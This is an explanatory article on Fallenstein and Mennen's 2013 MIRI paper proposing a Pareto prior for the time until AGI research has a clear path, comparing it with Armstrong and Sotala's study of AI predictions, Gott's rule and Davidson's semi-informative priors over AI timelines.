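# Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 paper "Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?"

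## What the paper set out to predict, and why

*Predicting AGI* is a working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen about forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, released it in December 2013. Fallenstein and Mennen asked how long it would take before people had a clear idea of how much work remained to reach AGI, rather than which year it would arrive. They argued for modelling that wait with a Pareto distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail.

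In MIRI's *New Paper*, the post announcing the release, the institute introduced Fallenstein as one of its research associates and Mennen as a student at the University of California, Berkeley. Fallenstein had become an associate a year earlier, while studying mathematics at the University of Vienna, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. (MIRI went by that name until 2013.)

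Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Tom Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a 2021 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, also requires that the programs do the work for no more than a human would cost. Davidson dates the field of AI to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth and says AGI has been one of its central aims ever since.

The forecast is a *prior*, the probability distribution someone holds before considering the specific evidence on a question. For example, before examining a coughing patient, a doctor can base a prior for pneumonia on how common it is among people with coughs, then update it after seeing an X-ray. For AGI, the specific evidence would be facts about particular algorithms, chips and results. Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to know what a reasonable person should believe with almost none of that evidence, knowing little more than that researchers had worked on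 the problem for decades and still could not tell how far they had to go.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2013

Many predictions of when AGI would arrive already existed. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the inventor Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated technology trends and estimated that computers could emulate a human brain around 2029. The philosopher David Chalmers would say only that AGI would arrive this century. Seth Baum and colleagues had surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median estimate for superhuman AGI was 2045.

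Respondents to a larger survey from the same period disagreed widely, which the median answers alone don't show. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups to give the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% answers had a standard deviation of 153 years and a mean of 2081, four decades after their median. The form allowed any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could have greatly increased the standard deviation.

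The most direct study of whether such dates deserved any trust had come out a year before the paper. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with 50% likelihood from a probability estimate, and the median expert's date from a panel. If a predictor had dated only some weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

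Expert predictions of when AI would arrive were commonly fifty years apart, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well. They also tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lifetimes. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. The data supported this better, since 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. These results were unsurprising, because psychologists know that experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and people forecasting a machine that has never existed get none.

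But one of the study's main findings was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have an "expert authority" column, one of several recording how a predictor had reached a date, and exactly 62 entries carried that label. So the "experts" were a mixture of experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

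MIRI has since put a warning above its 2012 summary of the study, worded as if the error touched all the findings. The damage is narrower than that. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, conceded the comparison between experts and non-experts but held on to the rest: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect skill here. Armstrong's re-analysis, which Grace published, supports Sotala on the disagreement. It sorts the predictors by field:

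| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the groups plainly differ, though the original paper had denied it. Among mainstream AI researchers, nearly as many predictions were for more than 75 years away as for the popular range of 10 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala's claim that current expert predictions resemble the failed ones of the past also used the mislabelled group, and it should carry less weight than they gave it.

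In 2012, the Singularity Institute concluded that error bars on AGI forecasts should be wider, because nobody could say with confidence that AGI was near or far off. That advice is sound but incomplete, because it does not specify what the wide distribution should look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, ran into the same difficulty in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He saw no way to get strong information about when AI would begin to improve itself explosively, and wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He added that even this ignorance has to correspond to some distribution over decades. His own median was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, who had also worked as a researcher at the institute. A draft of the report gave their medians as about 2035 and about 2080, but Yudkowsky cut the dates after a reader asked how he had calculated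 the earlier one. Both men had very broad ranges and worked closely with the same small group of people, yet their distributions implied quite different plans.

### From take-off to taxiing

Fallenstein and Mennen compare AGI to an aircraft taking off. They predict "when it will start taxiing to the runway" (introduction) rather than when it will take off. *Taxiing* is the state in which people have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, and the *time to taxi* is the wait until that state begins.

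The example of a river with no bridge shows why this is easier. A resident who sees no piers, cranes or planning notice can be sure that nobody will drive across next month, but can't be nearly as sure that no planning notice will go up next month, since a notice can appear without visible warning. Once it is up, with drawings and a budget, the resident can predict the opening date, give or take the usual delays.

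Let *T* be the time to taxi and *D* the time from the start of taxiing to AGI. The total wait for AGI is then *T* + *D*. Suppose that *D* could not be shorter than five years. Then, as long as taxiing has not begun, the probability of AGI within five years is zero, whatever the distribution of *T*. The distribution for the total wait must therefore begin with a period of zero probability, and a forecaster needs an opinion about how AGI projects unfold to set the length of that period. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, contains an example of such a belief, that AGI will not come in the next six years, "but after that we don't know". The distribution of *T* has no such period because taxiing could begin tomorrow, so a forecaster who knows very little can use a simple curve that starts falling from the present day.

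*T* alone gives only a date before which AGI should not be expected. Predicting the date of AGI itself also requires an estimate of *D*.

The move also depends on AGI having precursors at all. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions that AI will come from "grind" (a lot of work and money) from predictions that it will need new insights. People estimate grind fairly well but are much worse at predicting insights. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. On this view, taxiing starts when the missing insights have been found and only grind remains. But if the last missing insight were also enough to build AGI almost at once, *D* would be close to zero, and an absence of precursors would be no reassurance.

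### What would count as taxiing

The first nuclear reactor is a good example of a project in this state, although Yudkowsky describes it for a different purpose. Enrico Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so his team could count the layers still to go. Yudkowsky argued that in 2013 nobody understood the space of cognitive algorithms well enough to do anything comparable for AI.

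A confident date is not enough, as Moravec's prediction shows. He calculated that matching a human brain would take about a hundred teraflops of computing power, and predicted when supercomputers would reach it. They reached it in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but AGI did not follow, because hardware turned out not to be the missing part. An impressive new AI system would count only if researchers could learn something from it about what was left to do.

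Some cases show how loose the definition of taxiing is. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a plan for reaching AGI by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Armstrong and Sotala thought there was a convincing argument that only laborious work remained on this route. Even so, taxiing had presumably not started, since a list of the remaining steps is not an estimate of how long they will take. But an AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen's paper describes taxiing as the research community having a clear *path* to AGI, and the brain-scanning plan fits that description better.

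The paper also leaves open who must have a clear idea before taxiing begins. The introduction refers to "we", and the abstract to the AI research community. A single laboratory might see the way ahead years before it published anything, and a community might stay divided long after some of its members were right. It is also unclear how precise the idea must be. The median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey put 53 years between the 10% and 90% dates, which is too wide a range to count as a clear idea, but it is hard to say whether taxiing would begin when the range shrank to twenty years or to five. The model treats the start of taxiing as an event with a date, but in practice the uncertainty might shrink gradually, or shrink and then widen again when a promising approach failed.

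### Why the shape of the curve matters

According to MIRI's announcement, Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as the normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve).

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. It uses two curves for the time to taxi, one normal and one Pareto, each with a median of fifty years. The normal curve has a standard deviation of twenty years. On the Pareto curve, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is 50/(50 + *t*).

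| Chance that taxiing begins within | Normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 17% |
| 20 years | 7% | 29% |
| 50 years | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 99% | 67% |

A planner who knew only the median would treat the two cases alike, even though AGI is about seven times as likely to arrive within ten years under the Pareto curve as under the normal curve. Widening the normal curve doesn't really fix this. To match the Pareto curve's 17% chance within ten years, it would need a standard deviation of about 41 years, which would put about 11% of its probability on dates already in the past.

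This question mattered to MIRI's decisions about money and staff. At the end of 2012 the institute had announced that it would shift from building a movement to doing research, and had left rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The reader who asked about Yudkowsky's 2035 date recalled him saying that it affected how to divide resources between the two. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held that October, Yudkowsky also had little hope for a plan to approach an AGI project thirty years later and hand it a set of safety results.

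Still, the curve alone doesn't justify the emphasis on the short term. The Pareto curve in the example also puts a third of the probability beyond a hundred years, where the normal curve has less than 1%, so it moves probability from the middle to both ends. To favour the near end, a planner must also assume that only preparations for a late date can be postponed. That seems plausible for a lot of research, but less so for slow work such as training people or building institutions, which has to start early to be useful later. The length of *D* also matters. If taxiing began in five years but AGI took another thirty, people would still have a good deal of time to act and a much better idea of what they were preparing for.

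## The Pareto model and the arguments for it

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, since an atom that has lasted a century is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. An old person's hazard rate for dying rises every year. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a *Pareto distribution* for the time to taxi. Its hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to the time already waited, so doubling the wait halves the chance that it ends in the next month.

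From here on, let *T* be the number of years already waited, rather than the whole wait. The hazard rate is α/*T*, where the exponent α is a positive number that the forecaster has to choose. The chance that the event happens within the next *s* years is then

1 − (*T*/(*T* + *s*))^α

This follows from a general rule of survival analysis, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). The chance of still waiting is the exponential of minus the area under the hazard curve. The area under α/*t* between *T* and *T* + *s* is α ln((*T* + *s*)/*T*), so the chance is (*T*/(*T* + *s*))^α.

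The median further wait is *T*(2^(1/α) − 1). With α = 1 it equals the wait so far, and with α = 1/2 it is three times as long. The mean further wait is *T*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With α = 1, the event has an even chance of coming within the next *T* years, but small probabilities of enormous waits make the mean infinite. The median is therefore a safer guide.

According to the AI-generated abstract of the paper, Fallenstein and Mennen justified this curve by dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's rule of succession. The abstract does not include the steps of these arguments, so the derivations below are reconstructions from standard mathematics.

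### Dimensional analysis

Suppose a forecaster knows *T*, wants the chance of success within *s*, and knows of no other length of time that matters. A probability has no units, so the answer can't change when the forecaster measures *T* and *s* in months instead of years. It can therefore depend only on the ratio *s*/*T*. This property, called *scale invariance*, means that the chance of success while total effort doubles is the same however long the effort has lasted. For example, someone who has waited 20 years must give success in the next 20 years the same chance that someone who has waited 57 years gives success in the next 57.

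Only a power law has this property. Let *g*(*c*) be the chance that the total wait grows by at least a factor of *c*. A wait that grows sixfold first doubles and then triples, and under scale invariance the chance of tripling doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. So *g*(6) = *g*(2) × *g*(3), and the same holds for any other pair of factors. The only decreasing functions that satisfy this rule are *c*^(−α), and setting *c* = (*T* + *s*)/*T* gives the Pareto formula.

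The argument can't determine α, because α is a pure number too. The chance of success while the effort doubles is 29% if α is 1/2, 50% if α is 1, and 75% if α is 2.

The scale-invariance argument works better for predicting when taxiing starts than for predicting AGI itself. If AGI must come at least some minimum time after taxiing starts, that minimum would be a natural unit of time, so the time until AGI would not be scale invariant.

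### Stable distributions

A distribution is *stable* if the sum of two independent draws from it has the same distribution, only stretched and perhaps shifted. The best-known example is the normal distribution. The sum of two independent draws from a normal distribution is also normal, with √2 times the spread. In general, the stretching factor for two draws is 2^(1/α), where α is at most 2. The normal distribution is the case α = 2, and all other stable distributions have at least one heavy tail.

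Adding two waits together shows why the heavy tails follow a power law. When the sum of two heavy-tailed waits is extremely long, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. The chance that the sum exceeds some very long time *x* is therefore about twice the chance that a single wait does. But stability means that the sum has the same distribution as a single wait multiplied by 2^(1/α). Dividing *x* by 2^(1/α) therefore roughly doubles the chance that a single wait exceeds it, and doing so again doubles it again, as in a power law with exponent α. This reasoning fails for the normal distribution, where a very large sum usually comes from two fairly large draws.

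One example is a random walk, a mechanism that Ord describes and credits to the writer Nassim Taleb. A quantity drifts up and down at random with no trend, and the event happens when it first crosses a threshold. The waiting times have a power-law tail with α = 1/2, which fits the stretching rule. Covering two units of distance takes two independent waits, one for each unit, and a random walk needs four times as long to cover twice the distance. The stretching factor is therefore 4, which equals 2^(1/α) when α = 1/2. Waiting times for AGI would follow this pattern if the research field wandered towards and away from an understanding of AGI without making steady progress.

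Taxiing might also require a long series of insights, each with its own heavy-tailed wait. The total wait would then approach a stable distribution. Waiting times must be positive, and stable distributions that allow only positive values all have α below 1, so this version makes long waits more likely.

The argument from stable distributions is the weakest of the three, since it has to assume a heavy tail from the start. If the individual waits have a finite variance, the central limit theorem applies and their total approaches a normal distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen rejected. Even a heavy-tailed stable distribution follows a power law only in its tail, so a forecaster in 2013 would need some reason to think that the 57 years since 1956 already counted as a long wait.

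### Laplace's rule with an unknown rate

Fallenstein and Mennen use Laplace's rule of succession as an argument for the Pareto distribution in section 3.3 of their paper, according to Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white. If every possible fraction of black balls is equally likely at the outset and the first *n* draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2).

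For waiting times, the counterpart of the urn is a constant hazard rate λ that nobody knows. Let the prior for λ be proportional to λ^(α−1). If the rate is λ, the chance of seeing nothing for *T* years is e^(−λ*T*), so each possible rate keeps a weight of λ^(α−1)e^(−λ*T*) after *T* years of failure. The chance of a further *s* years without success is the average of e^(−λ*s*) under those weights:

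∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−λ(*T*+*s*)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−λ*T*) dλ = (*T*/(*T* + *s*))^α

Both integrals run over all positive rates. The denominator equals a constant times *T*^(−α), and the numerator equals the same constant times (*T* + *s*)^(−α), so the constant cancels and the Pareto formula remains. With α = 1 the prior is uniform, like Laplace's. A smaller α puts more weight on very low rates, which leads to longer waits.

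In this model, a long run of failures lowers the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate because it is evidence against high rates, but the true rate never falls. The Pareto curve can therefore apply even if AGI research isn't getting harder.

The prior 1/λ makes the chance of success in any finite period zero, although it might seem more neutral. It is the fully scale-free choice, corresponding to α = 0, and gives the same weight to a rate between 1% and 10% a year as to one between 0.1% and 1%, and so on down. There are infinitely many such ranges towards zero, and 57 years of failure rule out hardly any of them, so all the probability ends up on rates that are practically zero. The discrete version, called the Haldane prior, has a similar defect. In Open Philanthropy's account, three sunrises would make it certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. Some less neutral prior is therefore unavoidable,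 and choosing it means choosing α.

The tail can remain Pareto even if the assumptions change considerably. Ord considers hazard rates that change as a power of time, *kt*^β, with a uniform prior for the unknown scale *k*, and gets a power-law tail with α = β + 1. So even if researchers' chance of success rose in proportion to the time since 1956, uncertainty about *k* would still produce a Pareto tail, with α = 2. The tail is no longer Pareto if the hazard rate grows exponentially, and it becomes exponential if the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some minimum.

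The same mechanism appears in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models the wait for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The wait is 1/(ε*g*), where *g* is a current growth rate and ε is an uncertain parameter that guarantees an explosion if it is positive. Because ε may be arbitrarily close to zero, the wait has a Pareto tail with α = 1 and an infinite mean, even though the explosion is certain to come. Under one illustrative prior, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years. The model's intrinsic randomness produces only an exponential tail, so the Pareto tail comes entirely from uncertainty about ε.

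### A worked example from 2013

Suppose the effort began in 1956, so that *T* was 57 when the paper came out. The table compares three values of α with a normal distribution whose median is also 57 years and whose standard deviation is 20 years.

| Time to taxi, from 2013 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 8% | 15% | 28% | under 1% |
| Within 30 years | 19% | 34% | 57% | 9% |
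| Between 40 and 90 years | 14% | 20% | 19% | 75% |
| Median further wait | 171 years | 57 years | 24 years | 57 years |

These are not the paper's own forecasts. The AI-generated abstract attributes two figures to it, 13% within 30 years and 20% between 40 and 90 years, but they can't both be right. Any Pareto curve of this form that gives 13% for the first period gives at most about 17% for the second, whatever the start date. The 20% matches α = 1 and a 1956 start, but those values would make the 30-year figure 34%.

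### The objection to a normal distribution

Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with a more fundamental objection to the normal distribution than its low short-term probabilities. The hazard rate keeps rising in the tail of a normal curve, so the longer AGI fails to arrive, the more confident the forecaster becomes that it will arrive soon. The normal curve in the table has a hazard rate of about 4% a year at its median, 2070. If taxiing still hadn't begun, the rate would be about 12% a year by 2110 and about 21% by 2150. Under the Pareto curve with α = 1, the rate falls from 1.8% a year in 2013 to 0.9% in 2070 and 0.5% in 2150.

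A rising hazard rate makes sense if you know roughly when a process must end. If trains run every ten minutes, a person who has waited nine is right to be more confident that one will arrive in the next minute. But a forecaster who knows almost nothing about AGI knows of no such deadline, and a century of failure ought to suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. Open Philanthropy's report raises the same objection to a constant known hazard rate, under which even 10,000 years of failed effort would leave the chance of success next year unchanged.

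So the objection is a good reason to choose a distribution whose hazard rate eventually falls. It doesn't favor the Pareto distribution over others with this property, such as the log-normal.

### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

The physicist J. Richard Gott had reached the α = 1 formula a different way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and estimated that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. His method, which he published in 1993, is based on the assumption that the present is a random moment in a thing's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that the present falls in the middle 95% of that lifetime, in which case the remaining time is between 1/39 of the thing's current age and 39 times that age. For AGI in 2013, the method gives a range from about a year and a half to 2,223 years.

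Gott (2007) reported evidence for the rule in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. He had tested it on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 article appeared. The 95% range was right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. All 40 of the New York plays and musicals that had closed by then also closed within their ranges.

These tests show less than they seem to, partly because the top of each range is about 1,500 times the bottom. Ord also shows that if people estimate everyone's remaining life as equal to their current age, once in every year of each person's life, half the estimates will be too high and half too low. This happens even though the method is terrible for human lifespans. A baby would be expected to live a few more months, and a 90-year-old another 90 years.

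Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, illustrated this objection with dogs. He listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues in his physics department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won every bet. Caves argued that Gott's assumption about random moments is harmless while the age is unknown but useless for prediction once it is known, when the prediction depends entirely on the prior for the total lifespan.

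Gott took the prior probability of a total duration *t* to be proportional to 1/*t*, then multiplied by another 1/*t* because any particular age is less likely to be observed in a longer life. Caves rejected the second step. He argued that someone who learns a thing's age should rule out lifespans shorter than that age and leave the rest of the prior as it was. Under this procedure, only a prior proportional to 1/*t*² gives Gott's rule. A 1/*t* prior gives the same useless answer as the prior 1/λ, with all the probability on endless waits.

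Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, replied that Gott never meant the rule for cases where better information exists. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for minutes and another that has been erupting for years. Seeing the second stop at that moment would be far more surprising, so its age must be evidence of a longer future. That seems right, but it supports only a falling hazard rate, not any particular value of α. Caves himself allowed that Gott's rule is the best bet when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales, which is the premise of the dimensional argument.

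The *Lindy effect* is a more general name for this tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Ord shows that its two exact versions are incompatible. The lifespan has a Pareto distribution with α = 1 if the median remaining life always equals the present age, and with α = 2 if the mean does. "It will probably take as long again" is therefore too vague to settle a forecast. For taxiing in 2013, the two versions give a 34% and a 57% chance that it would end within 30 years.

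### The start date and other choices

The start date matters about as much as α. Davidson later tried start dates of 1800, with the Industrial Revolution, and 2000, when enough computing power to run a human brain may have become affordable. With α = 1, a forecaster in 2013 would get a 12% chance of AGI within 30 years using the 1800 start date and 70% using 2000. Very recent start dates give absurd answers, such as a 50% chance that a one-year-old field succeeds in its second year. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events to the 50% it gives to the first step.

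It is also not obvious that the model should count years, since the dimensional argument doesn't determine which quantity to use. If researchers' total effort to date grows by 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years. Scale invariance in effort with α = 1 then implies a constant 50% chance of success per decade, whereas counting in years gives 15% for the decade after 2013.

The formula also implies that taxiing will begin eventually, since the chance of still waiting shrinks towards zero. Allowing a 10% probability in 2013 that it never will would make little difference at first, lowering the 30-year figure from 34% to 31%.

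The more serious assumption is that forecasters know only how much time has already been spent. Forecasters in 2013 also knew what existing programs could do and how quickly computers were getting faster, which supplied at least one natural unit of time. Caves thought that current information about a process usually predicts its future better than a carefully formulated prior, and Gott agreed that actual data should take precedence over his rule. But while nobody knew how to use such information to estimate how much work remained before AGI, a prior based on elapsed time was a reasonable place to start.

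## Later priors built on the same reasoning

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy applied this kind of reasoning to the arrival of AGI itself. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only yearly updates on how much labour and computing power had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI. He asked what probability that person should assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year. Davidson called the answer a *semi-informative prior* because the person may also consider how long other ambitious technologies took to develop.

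### What Davidson took from the paper

In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with the idea of forecasting precursors. He gives the example that a prior based on elapsed time would be more useful for predicting the first clear signs of a large civilisation on Mars than for predicting the civilisation itself. He also adopts their objection to normal distributions and treats their Pareto prior as a special case of his own framework.

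In one passage, however, Davidson describes their Pareto distribution as covering the total time until AGI, when it covers the time to taxi. His own forecasts are for AGI, so his numbers and theirs are for different events. The mistake also affects his criticism of the Pareto prior, because someone in 1957 could have had good reason to think AGI was far off without having good reason to think taxiing was.

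### The four inputs

The framework treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Four inputs determine the forecast:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before anyone has seen a failure.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. The higher it is, the less each failure changes the estimate.
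- The *start date* is when failures begin to count as evidence.
- The *trial definition* is the amount of effort that makes up one trial, such as a year of research.

After *n* failed trials, the forecaster's chance of success on the next one is

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

where γ is the inverse of the first-trial probability and α is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2 and α = 1. With γ = 100 and α = 1, the 64 failures from 1957 to 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/164.

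Davidson chose α by asking how much a run of failures should change the estimated probability of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success. With α = 0.1, the estimate would fall to 1/1100, which he found much too large a change, even though a century of failure would happen about 37% of the time if the yearly chance really were 1/100. With α = 10, it would fall only to 1/110, which he found too small a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

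The first-trial probability matters far more, and for this Davidson compared AGI with four groups of cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them had succeeded, so he allowed for the missing failures and arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300. The other groups were weaker guides:

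- Only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions seemed to him to have transformed work and society as AGI would, which suggested a figure below 1/130.
- Scientists are trying to build many other transformative technologies. A figure above 1/100 for each of them would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, according to data from the research group AI Impacts, have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

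Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. With α = 1, an estimate of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort and a 50% chance within about 300 years. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, rightly stresses how much depends on these comparisons. It mistakenly gives the central first-trial probability as 4%. The correct figure is 1/300, which results in a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

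The start date matters less here than in a pure Pareto prior. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so the count of failed years could start in 5000 BC, which would add almost 7,000 years. Technology changed very slowly for most of that period, so when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, those years counted for only 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

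### How the framework relates to the Pareto prior

The update rule can be written as α/(*n* + αγ). Since the Pareto hazard rate is α/*T*, Davidson's framework is very nearly a Pareto prior with αγ years of failure added. With γ = 300 and α = 1, this adds 300 years, so the framework gives roughly the same forecast as a Pareto prior would if AI research had begun in 1656.

Once *n*/α is far larger than γ, the extra years hardly matter, and the curve approaches a Pareto distribution with exponent α. Davidson showed this by simulation rather than proof. Under Laplace's rule, the curve already matched the Pareto distribution very well by 1970, after 14 failures, but with his central inputs, reaching such a close match would take thousands of years.

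In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson accepts the Pareto curve as a special case but gives it little weight because it is scale-invariant. After one year of failure, it gives the next year the same chance of success as it gives the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. Davidson thought the chance for the single year should be much lower, because even before anyone tried, people had good reason to expect AGI to be hard. The Pareto prior, like Laplace's rule, leaves that reason out, so past failure is the only ground for doubt.

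This seems clearly right for a field in its second year, but less clear for one in its sixth or seventh decade. Davidson accepts scale invariance once an effort has lasted much longer than anyone expected, since by then the failures are the main reason for doubt. So the disagreement is about whether six decades is a long time for a problem like AGI. Someone who expected AGI to take twenty years should now reason much as Fallenstein and Mennen did, while someone who expected three centuries has learned little from six decades without success.

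### The chance of AGI by 2036

Davidson used 2036 as his main date. Laplace's rule, with yearly trials from 1956, gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year chance rises to 99%. Replacing the first-trial probability of 1/2 with 1/300 cuts the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 20% to 4%.

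Counting calendar years doesn't account for how fast the field is growing. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. Davidson counted each fixed percentage increase in total research to date as one trial, so AI gets more than two trials for every one in a typical field. More trials also mean more past failures, but these lower the estimate only a little when the first-trial probability is as low as 1/300. The central figure rises to 8%.

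The computing power used for the largest AI systems had grown even faster, because computation was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it. Counting percentage increases in this computing power raises the central figure to 15%.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
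| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined central estimate, Davidson gave each trial definition an initial weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards whichever of these had made the absence of AGI by 2020 most likely. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. According to Epoch AI, the combined forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and has a median somewhere after 2100. Davidson chose the initial weights by intuition, and putting all the weight on the computing-power definition would nearly double the 2036 figure.

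The framework does not account for what AI systems can do. Davidson acknowledged that this made its near-term figures too high in 2021, when the best systems were clearly not close to AGI. His simplest correction was to assume that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Ignoring progress in AI can also make the figures too low later on. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026 if AGI has still not arrived, however much AI systems have improved. The 2026 model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* keeps a Pareto tail but avoids this problem by starting from a current growth rate.

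### The defence of Laplace's rule

In an online discussion of the report, one reader disputed that Laplace's rule was too optimistic. The reader argued that a 50% chance of AGI in the first year was not so far from the mood in 1956, when the Dartmouth researchers were extremely hopeful. The reader also pointed out that the length of a trial stops mattering after a while, and that the rule gives about 10% for AGI by 2036 if AGI is ruled out until 2028, which is close to Davidson's 8%.

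The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8% rules out AGI only until the end of 2020. On the reader's assumption, Davidson's estimate falls to about 4%. He accepted that early optimism gave some reason to raise the first-trial probability, but not to anywhere near 50%, since even his examples of fast technological progress took more than fifty years on average. He also agreed about the length of a trial, but noted that it stops affecting the result only once Laplace's rule gives a high probability that AGI would already have arrived.

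That last point is the most damaging for Laplace's rule, which in 1956 would have given AGI a 98% chance of arriving by 2020. A forecaster who started with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed the rule would have been about 94% sure by 2020 that it was impossible, and would have given it only about a 1% chance of arriving by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, Open Philanthropy's figures are 29% for impossibility and 6% for AGI by 2036. The lower starting probability produces a higher forecast because it makes the failures less surprising, and so weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

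The reader's other, stronger worry is that people may call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because they know that decades of work have failed to produce it. If so, a low first-trial probability counts those failures twice. Davidson thought that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative.

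### Whether research is a series of trials

A commenter on a forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the prior "useless". The commenter argued that AGI research has no clear first trial, and that the chance assigned to one would have no bearing on later trials. In the commenter's view, researchers build on earlier work, so AGI could not have arrived in 1957 but might arrive once enough pieces are in place.

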